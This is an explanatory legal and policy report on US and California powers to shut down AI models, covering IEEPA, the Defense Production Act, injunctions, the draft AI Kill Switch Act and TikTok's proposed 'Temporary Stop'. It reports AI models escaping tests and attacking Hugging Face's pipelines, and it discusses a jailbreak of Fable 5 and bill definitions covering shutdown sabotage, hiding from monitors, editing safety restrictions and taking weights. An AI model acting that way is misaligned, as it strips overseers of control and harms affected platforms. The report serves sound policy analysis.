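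Two federal judges blocked the plan before it took effect. Both relied on limits in IEEPA that bar the president from regulating certain things "directly or indirectly". One limit protects personal communications that involve no transfer of anything of value. Another protects the import and export of "informational materials" such as films, photographs and news feeds, and may also limit export controls like those of June. Congress added this second protection in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and broadened it in 1994 to cover newer media.

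In a case that TikTok users brought in Pennsylvania, the judge found that the government's prohibitions indirectly regulated informational materials because they would stop more than 100 million Americans from sharing material with one another and with users abroad. The government had argued that it was regulating only business deals.

In its own documents, the government gave two goals for the ban, to stop Americans' data from going to China and to stop Chinese propaganda from coming in. ASIL Insights (2021) explains that Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, found that both goals concerned informational materials. He also thought the ban would probably violate the protection for personal communications.

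These were preliminary rulings on what the challengers were likely to prove, and no appeals court settled the matter. But they suggest how an AI company might fight an IEEPA order. Under the Pennsylvania approach, the company would point to the text and pictures that its customers could no longer receive across borders. Under Nichols's approach, the result would depend heavily on the government's reasons. An order meant to stop the model from sending hacking instructions abroad would target information, but if officials wanted to stop it from breaking into computers, the lost conversations could be a side effect, which IEEPA permits.

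Chatbots raise two further difficulties. A Treasury regulation allows the government to restrict informational materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of a transaction, and a chatbot's answer does not exist until a user asks for it. Nichols refused to treat that rule as blanket permission, but another judge might. A company would also struggle to use the protection for personal communications. Nichols held that a message stays protected even if the platform carrying it makes money, as long as the people communicating don't exchange anything of value. A paying chatbot user communicates only with the company's model, so the subscription itself might count as such an exchange.

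In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, because a tariff is a tax and none of the powers Congress listed in the Act includes raising revenue. The list does include prohibiting transactions, which the Court gave as an example of what IEEPA allows. The decision therefore leaves the method used against TikTok available, subject to the same protections.

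Part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion could still be used to challenge an AI shutdown. He wrote that Congress must clearly authorise a power of such economic and political importance, even in an emergency statute, and he counted against the tariffs the fact that no president had used IEEPA to impose them in nearly fifty years. A president who used IEEPA to turn off an American company's service to Americans could expect the same objection, and could also face it under section 706 if he stretched "wire communication" to cover AI chips. However, only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. Roberts also relied on the Constitution's grant of the taxing power to Congress alone, which is not true of every power that touches foreign affairs.

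### Forcing a company to supply

In a separate dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company open its technology to unrestricted military use, and officials warned that they might invoke the Defense Production Act. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) describes the Act as a Korean War law that lets the president make companies put government orders first when national defence requires it. Presidents have since used it to get medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, keep gas and electricity flowing to California and speed up production of baby formula.

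In all these cases the government wanted more of something. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy expert at Vanderbilt, told AP that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. Using it to make a company stop production would depart even further from past use.

The Act also gives the president an indirect way to stop a service, because it lets him allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. He could claim so much of a company's computing power for the military that little remained for the public. But the military would need a real use for it, and the Act restricts control over the general distribution of materials in the civilian market unless they are scarce and essential to defence. Officials whose real aim was to take a dangerous model off the market would have trouble defending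 such an order, especially since the company would then be running the model for the military.

The Defense Production Act may be more useful before a shutdown than during one, because officials could use it to collect information that helps them decide whether a shutdown is necessary. In 2023 President Biden invoked it to require AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump later revoked that order.

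The Pentagon eventually designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* calls this a "procurement blacklist". The designation affects military purchasing but does not require the company to stop serving the public.

### Asking a judge

An attorney general can ask a court to stop a company from breaking the law, without any declaration of war or emergency. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge forbid any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice at the attorney general's request. Other states have similar consumer protection laws. The US attorney general has narrower tools, such as a statute for stopping ongoing fraud.

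In November 2015, New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman sent letters telling DraftKings and FanDuel that their paid online fantasy sports contests were illegal gambling, and then asked a court to stop them. On December 11, about a month after his first letters, a judge ordered both companies to stop operating in the state. An appeals judge suspended the order the same day.

The case shows that a court can order a popular online service to stop, and how slow and uncertain the process can be. Judges can act faster by issuing a temporary restraining order, which can take only hours and, in a real emergency, may come before they hear from the company. To keep a service shut down for longer in federal court, the government would normally have to pass the test that Nichols applied to TikTok. It must show that it is likely to win, that irreparable harm will follow without an injunction, that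 the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest.

The attorney general also needs a legal violation to sue over. A company would be vulnerable to a suit if it lied about its safeguards or kept selling a tool that it knew customers were using for fraud. A company that followed the law and lost control of its model anyway might not have committed an unfair business practice, although the attorney general could argue that it had created a public nuisance. A judge would normally limit the order to the unlawful conduct, which might mean disabling one capability and leaving the rest of the service running.

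### Which power fits which emergency?

| Power | What must happen first | Who decides | Could it stop an American company's hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706, radio | Proclamation of war, threat of war, national emergency or a need to preserve neutrality | President | No, though it could stop some phones from connecting |
| Section 706, wire | Proclamation of war or threat of war involving the US | President | Probably, by closing a data centre's network connections |
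| SOP 303 | A crisis in which phones pose a danger | State or federal homeland security officials | No, it covers only mobile networks |
| IEEPA | National emergency over a mainly foreign threat | President, usually through a department | For foreign customers, perhaps; for Americans, doubtful |
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need for what the company makes | President, usually through a department | Only by diverting its computing power, which would be easy to challenge |
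| Attorney general's injunction | Evidence that the company is breaking a law | Judge | Yes, as far as needed to stop the violation |
| Export controls | A risk from foreign access | Commerce Department | In practice yes, as in June, but on doubtful authority |

An injunction is the soundest way to stop a domestic AI service today, if the company is breaking a law and a judge agrees that the harm justifies it. During a war or the threat of one, the president could probably cut a data centre's connections under section 706 of the Communications Act, but this would also disconnect everyone else who uses the building.

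If foreigners were misusing a model in peacetime, export controls and IEEPA would give officials a reasonable case for cutting off particular foreign users. The case for cutting off everyone would be much weaker, although the company might end up cutting everyone off anyway, as happened in June.

The largest gap is that none of these powers clearly lets an official order an American company to turn off its model if the company loses control of it in peacetime but has broken no law. The official could ask, and most companies would probably agree if they could see the danger. If one refused, the government would have to rely on a broad reading of a statute written for another purpose or persuade a judge that the company was causing a public nuisance.

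## What would the American AI shutdown proposals require?

The AI Kill Switch Act would fill most of this gap. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an American company to stop its model in peacetime, without showing that the company had broken any law. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, according to House records. Congress has not passed it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce a new bill.

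Lieu's office posted the text as a draft dated July 13. The draft would add a section to the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would act through CISA's director.

### Which companies would count

In the draft for the US House of Representatives, the duties apply to a company that runs a "covered technology", offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. A covered technology is an AI system developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary would calculate this amount from current American cloud prices, even if the company's own chips cost less to run.

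A threshold in dollars covers different models as prices change. If cloud computing prices halved, a model that took $150 million of computing would take only $75 million and would no longer count. The Secretary could correct for this, because the draft requires new definitions of both the companies and the systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider national security, the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do, how companies make the weights available, and anything else that seemed relevant. A later Secretary could therefore change both thresholds substantially without going back to Congress.

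The revenue test may not cover new models, because it counts revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026 and had earned nothing in 2025. If a court applied the test to each model separately, every new model would be exempt until at least the following January, even though new models worry officials most. The sponsors can't have wanted this, and a court would more likely add up the revenue from all of a company's large models, but it would still be better to fix the wording.

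A developer that only publishes its model weights for download would not qualify, since it offers no hosted service. A cloud company that sells access to other developers' models might qualify if it earned enough from those sales. Including such companies would help in a case like the June order, when Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off customers on Bedrock. The draft exempts anyone who runs or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

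### What they would have to build

CISA would have 90 days to write a rule requiring the companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The companies would also have to be able to suspend a "use pattern", such as a certain kind of hacking request coming from many accounts at once. Either the company or the Secretary could identify the account or pattern as a risk.

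Ted Lieu's office advertises the bill as establishing a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The draft is weaker than that. It only obliges the Secretary to *consider* requiring graduated measures when writing the rule. The measures on the list are:

- slowing the model down, or limiting users' access or the computing power it gets
- disabling or restricting one capability
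- suspending the system
- shutting it down
- moving whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version

The last of these could matter a great deal to a hospital or bank that had built a model into its daily work. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary could comply with the law by considering all this and then requiring only the four basic abilities, which might leave companies no better prepared for a precise order than Anthropic was in June.

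The draft does not require the switch to be tested. CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but these would be due 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule.

A company would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. Nonpublic information it gave the Secretary would be exempt from federal, state and local freedom of information laws.

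### What could trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft defines this as any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
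- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The draft's examples of loss of control are a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, subverts its monitoring or obtains its own weights without permission.

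Only the second kind of incident has to involve harm. A coding agent that deleted a log entry to hide a mistake from its monitors would arguably meet the definition, even if the mistake was trivial. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

The Secretary could use the emergency power only after the incident has happened. If the Secretary learned that a model was likely to escape next week, but no incident had yet occurred, the power would not apply. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, praised it for empowering the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the draft uses the words "credible risk" only for the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare.

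The definition also excludes anything that happens in red-teaming or "other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Companies need some exclusion like this because good safety testing consists largely of provoking bad behaviour, and they would soon test less if they risked a shutdown every time they succeeded.

### The Hugging Face breach

Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face breach and the June export order in support of their bill, but their definition does not obviously cover either event.

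Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems, and on July 21 OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked Hugging Face's data pipelines while OpenAI was testing the models internally, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). OpenAI called the event "unprecedented" and promised to keep reviewing it with Hugging Face. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack involved hundreds of AI agents, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

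Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) reported that the bill's draft is three days older than even Hugging Face's first announcement, although Anadolu Agency described OpenAI's disclosure as the bill's immediate catalyst. The breach may have helped the sponsors win support for the bill, but it probably didn't shape the definition, which may be why the definition fits the breach so badly.

OpenAI could argue that the whole attack took place during a structured test and so was not a covered incident. The government could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as happening "in a controlled environment", and that models inside another company's network are no longer in one. OpenAI might then argue that the attack took place during "other structured testing", a term the draft does not define.

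The government's reading is better, because the exclusion exists to let companies provoke dangerous behaviour safely, and Hugging Face never agreed to be part of the experiment. But OpenAI's reading is not absurd, and the question is worth settling before an emergency. When Newsom's office announced California's proposals in November, it cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If the exclusion covers escapes, the Act would not apply to much of what its sponsors are worried about.

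If the exclusion does not apply and the damage was below $100 million, the government would most naturally argue that the breach was a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI might reply that the models were only working on the task it had set them, so only their method was unintended. That would be a weak defence if the models had changed or bypassed safety restrictions to get out, since the draft lists unauthorised changes to safety restrictions as an example of loss of control.

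The Act applies to companies that make "such technology" available to third parties. GPT-5.6 had outside users by the end of June, but a company could argue that the Act does not cover a model it used only internally. In an August interview, Lieu gave unauthorised hacks by advanced models as the reason to pass the bill this year (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Clauses on escapes from testing and on unreleased models would make it much clearer that the bill deals with such hacks.

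### The jailbreak behind the June order

The Fable 5 jailbreak would almost certainly not meet the proposals' requirements for a shutdown. Amazon's researchers were testing the model's safeguards. Nobody died, and there was no known economic damage. The model did what its users asked and did not resist shutdown or hide from its monitors.

A government lawyer might argue that a jailbreak is a loss of control because the jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. That reading would cover nearly every successful jailbreak, and it fits poorly with the draft's examples, which all concern things the system does against instructions or without authorisation. Even if a court accepted the argument, the testing exclusion would still be an obstacle.

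Lieu's office nevertheless presents the bill as a remedy for what happened in June, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and for any future model with "insufficient guardrails". The bill would let the Secretary act if criminals used a jailbroken model to do $100 million of damage, because the developer would not have intended that conduct. But weak safeguards alone would not allow the Secretary to act before the damage occurred. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to take Fable 5 offline because of Amazon's finding would again have to use export controls.

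### From the order to the court

An order could require any of the four basic actions or another proportionate measure. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system has been doing), which would keep evidence for investigators and allow the company to restart the model later. It would also have to tell operators and users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the actions ordered, but the draft sets no deadline.

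The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore be offline for a week before its request was resolved.

The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order, without waiting for the Secretary's answer. Federal appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and the draft does not remove that power, so a company with a strong case might get its model back within days. The draft expressly gives this right to appeal only to the company that received the order, so a customer like Legion LegalTech would again have to find another legal basis for going to court.

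An order would have no expiry date and no test for when the Secretary must lift it. A Secretary could therefore bargain over the terms, as Lutnick did in June, at least until a judge intervened.

### What refusing would cost

The maximum civil penalty for disobeying an order is $20 million a day. The maximum for breaking the Act's other rules, such as the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, is $2 million a day.

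These penalties are modest for a firm with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day. The larger penalty is roughly 15% of that daily revenue and the smaller one about 1.5%. If the order covered everything the firm sells, it could keep the service running, pay the maximum fine every day and still take in about $117 million a day. The maximum fine equals the total revenue of a firm that brings in $7.3 billion a year. It would be ruinous for a firm that has just reached the $500 million threshold, which brings in about $1.4 million a day.

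This calculation exaggerates the incentive to refuse. An order would often concern one model, and if that model brought in less than 15% of the large firm's revenue, the maximum fine would cost more than obeying. Obeying would also reduce profit by less than it reduced revenue, since some of the revenue pays for the computing that serves customers.

The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal judge to order the firm to comply. Executives who ignored the order would be in contempt of court, which can mean escalating fines or jail. This threat would probably deter a very large company more than the daily penalty would. The Act has no criminal penalties, whereas Lutnick threatened them in his letter to Anthropic.

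The fine would also come slowly, because the Secretary would first have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, then consider factors such as the firm's good faith and earlier violations. Under another clause, a violation caused by a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism broke during an emergency and stayed broken for four weeks. The sponsors were probably thinking of paperwork and minor faults, but the clause has no exception for emergency orders.

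### Kennedy's emergency button

Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act has none of these mechanisms and lets the company decide whether to use the switch. It would apply to anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States. The bill would help if a company wanted to stop its model but couldn't, but it wouldn't compel an unwilling company to do so.

On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, did so. Anews reported that Paul thought such an open-ended mandate could reach AI throughout the economy, and that he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy declined because another study could delay action. According to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul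 Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, he admitted that his bill was imperfect but doubted that his colleagues would otherwise get off their "ice cold, lazy butts".

Paul's objection is reasonable against a mandate without clear limits but weaker against H.R. 9917, whose thresholds would exclude nearly all specialised medical software. A hospital tool built on a frontier model would still stop working if that model were shut down.

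The outlook in September was poor, though one senator's objection is little evidence of how the other 99 would vote. The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's bill, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or an AI safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley.

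The November elections somewhat improved the proposals' chances of passing. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democrats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House, and sees signs, though not clear ones, that kill switches could win very large majorities in both parties. If every Democrat agreed, a bill would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin also mentions the option of attaching AI provisions to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway.

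### California vetoes a switch, then asks for one

California came close to requiring developers to be able to shut down their AI models two years before Congress took up the idea. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". H.R. 9917 would apply much later, once a company is earning hundreds of millions of dollars. The timing matters for loss of control because a model can misbehave during training or internal testing, as OpenAI's did.

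Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main reason, quoted in PYMNTS's *California Governor Blocks AI Safety Bill, Calls for More Targeted Approach*, was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917, which also uses a $100 million threshold.

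The next year he signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis written while legislators were still amending the bill, its shutdown provision only required disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down.

By September 2026 Newsom had changed his mind about the kill switch. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on September 18, refers in its preamble to people apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI products and to AI agents, sometimes working together, defeating companies' security protocols. The order gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the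 subjects included outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the companies' safety frameworks, wider incident reporting and a way to require a kill switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order itself did not require any company to install one.

Four outside experts advised the agencies: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

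### "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond"

The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state be able to order "an immediate shutdown in an emergency", according to the California governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This goes well beyond SB 1047, which dealt with a company's ability to shut down its own model.

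Officials could use this power when they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises an Anadolu Agency report. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

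The developer would have the first chance to act. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* describes a power for cases in which the developer "cannot or will not" contain the danger. This limit is sensible because the developer knows its own systems best, but it could cause delays if officials and the developer disagreed about whether containment was working.

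Companies would also have to prepare more thoroughly than under the federal bill. They would draw up containment protocols with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent specialists would regularly test these protocols, partly to check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, according to the same article.

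The deadline for reporting a serious incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or to 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. H.R. 9917 would allow much longer, at 15 days. The Secretary has to know about an incident to use the emergency power, and a company could lawfully keep quiet about one for that whole period.

The biggest difference from the federal bill is that California's officials could act on a threat before any incident had occurred. In the Hugging Face case, they would have had a good argument for an order while the models were still outside OpenAI's control, if they had known about the situation and OpenAI had failed to stop the models. The imminent danger would have ended once OpenAI regained control. Anthropic declined to take Fable 5 offline when officials asked in June, so the condition about an unwilling company might have been met. But nobody has published compelling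 evidence that the jailbreak threatened an imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic had a less restrictive measure available, the classifier it later added.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut their models down. Newsom is promoting this requirement two years after he objected to a bill because it focused only on large systems. The report would also set baseline safety standards for other developers, which would only partly answer his objection.

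None of this is law yet. On December 1, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. Newsom did not name the lawmakers, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also planned another executive order so that agencies could start preparing before any bill passes.

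He wants a special session to pass the bills before he leaves office in January. But the new legislature does not meet until December 7, and Wolffe thinks the decision will more likely fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra calls the report a starting point and has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

### Could federal law override a California order?

Federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state law, so Congress could certainly override a California shutdown power by passing a statute that reserved the subject for the federal government. The policy analyst Dean Ball favours such a law for frontier models, arguing that their development is plainly interstate commerce and a matter of national security. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes his argument at length. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's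 AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Newsom has instead asked Congress either to adopt California's framework or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", which would leave states free to be stricter.

President Trump cannot cancel state AI statutes by executive order. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* describes his order of December 2025, which told federal agencies to challenge, pre-empt or otherwise neutralise state AI rules. Agencies can sue a state, or write rules that override its law if Congress has given them the authority, but they need a legal basis in a statute or the Constitution.

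The draft of H.R. 9917 has no general pre-emption clause and expressly overrides only state laws on disclosing information. If Congress passed it as drafted, California could probably still have its own shutdown power, but a court would set aside a state order that conflicted with a federal one.

If California told a company to delete a model's weights and the Secretary had told it to preserve them, the company could not obey both, and the federal order would override California's. The case would be harder if the Secretary ordered a slowdown and California ordered a full shutdown. The company could satisfy both by shutting down, but if the Secretary had chosen a slowdown to keep hospitals running, a judge might well find that California was obstructing the federal plan.

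A California order could also affect people in other states, because a company told to stop inference would stop it for customers in Texas as well. That is a reason for Congress to specify whether the states or the federal government has authority over shutdowns.

| Proposal | Duty to keep a shutdown capability | Who could order a shutdown | Trigger | Challenge and end of the order | Status in early December 2026 |
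|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917, July 13 draft) | Yes, for companies above the $100 million computing and $500 million revenue thresholds | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already occurred, outside structured testing | Petition within 48 hours, D.C. Circuit within 60 days; no expiry date | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes, for sellers of advanced models | Nobody in government; the company decides | None | No government order to challenge | Blocked in the Senate on September 16 |
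| SB 1047 (California) | Yes, before training a large model | No new power to order one | None | No new type of order to challenge | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (California) | Yes, with independent testing | State officials, if the company cannot or will not act | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Immediate effect, but a court could suspend it; officials lift it when the danger passes | Recommendations only; lawmakers have drafted bills |

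## Why did TikTok offer the US government a shutdown option, and why was it refused?

TikTok offered the US government a shutdown option in 2022 because its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, wanted to avoid selling the American business. Officials refused, mainly because they did not trust ByteDance to keep the agreement and doubted they would discover a breach in time to use the option.

### The order behind the offer

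The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that checks whether foreign investments in American businesses threaten national security. It can impose conditions on a deal or refer it to the president, who can block it, according to *TikTok and Oracle Ink Data-Storage Agreement*, a briefing by the law firm Vinson & Elkins.

CFIUS became involved because ByteDance had bought Musical.ly, another short-video app, in November 2017 and later moved most of Musical.ly's users to TikTok. The committee began asking questions in October 2019. In August 2020 it concluded that ByteDance's proposed safeguards were inadequate, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell everything it used to run TikTok in the United States. This order was separate from the ban that two federal judges blocked later that year.

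TikTok challenged the sale order in court, arguing among other things that CFIUS had no jurisdiction. In February 2021 the court paused the case so that the company could negotiate with the new Biden administration. Officials still worried about Chinese access to Americans' data and Chinese propaganda, the two concerns behind the 2020 ban. By TikTok's count, the negotiations included at least 14 meetings or calls and nine written presentations over the next two years. On August 23, 2022, TikTok submitted its last draft of a National Security Agreement.

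The agreement would have settled the dispute by letting ByteDance keep TikTok's American business. In return, TikTok would have dropped its legal claims over the sale order and accepted government supervision.

### What the draft agreement contained

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I of II* (2024) reproduces the roughly 90-page draft. A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would have taken over the work most likely to raise security concerns, such as handling Americans' data and moderating content. Lawfare, a website on national security law, explained that the subsidiary's board would have reported to CFIUS, not ByteDance.

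Oracle, an American cloud company, would have stored American users' protected data, and ByteDance could have seen it only under agreed exceptions. ByteDance could still have received public posts, data that users had agreed to share, and certain engineering and business data.

ByteDance's engineers, including some in China, would have kept writing TikTok's source code. Oracle would have inspected the code and every update, and only code Oracle had digitally signed could have gone into the American app.

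TikTok would also have paid for an independent monitor who owed a legal duty to the government. The monitor would have attended the subsidiary's board meetings and reported any actual or possible violation to officials within one day. Officials could have inspected the companies' American premises with a day's notice, or with none in an emergency.

Ama Adams, a CFIUS lawyer, told Forbes that the inspections and the outside monitor were fairly typical of such agreements, but that she had never seen language go so far in setting up a structure with "allegiance to the United States" (summarised in Ropes & Gray, 2023).

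### How the shutdown option would have worked

The draft calls the shutdown a "Temporary Stop". TikTok would have had three days to cut off users of its American platform after any of twelve events. In these events:

- TikTok failed to set up the new subsidiary, or to sign its contract with Oracle on time through its own fault.
- ByteDance gave the subsidiary or Oracle too little money to do its work.
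- ByteDance kept Oracle away from the source code or interfered with an inspection.
- Code that Oracle had not reviewed went into the American app, or TikTok missed a deadline for adding a security feature.
- Protected data lacked the agreed storage and access controls, or ByteDance had kept access to it after the deletion date, deliberately or through gross negligence.
- TikTok or ByteDance refused to remove somebody from a role when officials told it to.
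- The companies lacked a permission they needed to carry out the agreement, including permission from the Chinese government.

The last of these meant that if Beijing forbade ByteDance to comply, Americans would lose TikTok. The companies also agreed to be bound "regardless of impossibility or foreign compulsion".

Each of the twelve events obliged TikTok to act, so in principle nobody in government had to decide to start a shutdown. But six of them depended on a notice from Oracle or the subsidiary, or in one case on an audit finding. For three of those six, officials could stop the shutdown by stating in writing that the circumstances did not justify it.

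If TikTok failed to act, officials could tell Oracle to cut off TikTok's users. This was a sensible backup because Oracle would be running the servers and had no obvious reason to defy the US government on ByteDance's behalf.

The draft set no limit on how long a shutdown could last, so a "temporary" stop could have become permanent. TikTok could have returned only with officials' written consent, after they had decided "in their sole discretion" that the company had dealt with the problem. The shutdown would have applied only to the American platform, so users in other countries could have kept using TikTok.

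The option would have let the government shut down TikTok in response to what TikTok and ByteDance's *Petition for Review* (2024) calls "specified acts of noncompliance", but not just because officials thought TikTok was dangerous. Officials would have had sole discretion over when to end a shutdown. Some descriptions made the option sound broader. Silicon UK's *TikTok Offered US ‘Kill Switch’ Over Data Concerns* quotes one that describes a power to suspend TikTok at the government's "sole discretion" if the company broke certain rules.

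The shutdown threat was meant to make the companies respect the controls on data and source code. TikTok started building these controls, which it called Project Texas, without a signed agreement, and says it has spent more than $2 billion on them. By May 2024, the new subsidiary had more than 2,000 workers and Oracle held American users' data, according to a Washington Post story reprinted by the Sun Journal.

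TikTok could not set up the government's side of the arrangement alone. Oracle employees were reviewing the source code, but TikTok officials said at a briefing that the reviewers had no clear process for reporting anything alarming. Under the draft, a report from Oracle could have led to a shutdown within three days.

### Why officials refused

David Newman, a senior national security official at the Justice Department, explained the government's reasons in a July 2024 sworn declaration, which appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume II of II* (2024). His most basic objection was that the draft still let some American data go to China and let ByteDance's executives influence TikTok's American business.

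He also argued that any such agreement requires some trust, because officials cannot supervise a company's everyday decisions. Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services and forbids them to disclose such requests. ByteDance might therefore have had to break either Chinese law or its agreement with Washington, and officials did not expect it to keep the agreement.

ByteDance's conduct made matters worse. In December 2022, while officials were still considering the draft, Forbes reported that ByteDance employees had used internet addresses to track journalists. Newman also mentioned a children's privacy complaint against TikTok, but the Federal Trade Commission announced the complaint in June 2024, more than a year after the refusal, so it probably had little influence on it.

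Even with Oracle's help, officials doubted that they could detect a breach. According to Newman, ByteDance said TikTok's source code had 2 billion lines, about 40 times as many as Microsoft Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing the code would take three years even if nobody changed it, but the draft allowed 180 days for the first review. TikTok's side replied that standard industry methods would speed up the work.

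Even a perfect review would have missed some kinds of manipulation. TikTok's staff can promote a video by hand, a practice known as "heating" that has ordinary business uses. An inspector could confirm that the feature existed but could not tell from the code whether somebody had promoted a particular video for profit or for Beijing. Looking at the videos users saw would not reveal this either, because a video pushed by the Chinese government could look just like one that Americans enjoyed.

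The FBI could not fill this gap. Kevin Vorndran, the head of its counterintelligence division, said that it had no agents or analysts devoted to monitoring CFIUS agreements and would get involved only at another agency's request.

Newman thought the shutdown option was unrealistic because officials would have to learn of an imminent threat early enough to act, a possibility he considered "too remote". A shutdown also can't recover data that has already reached China.

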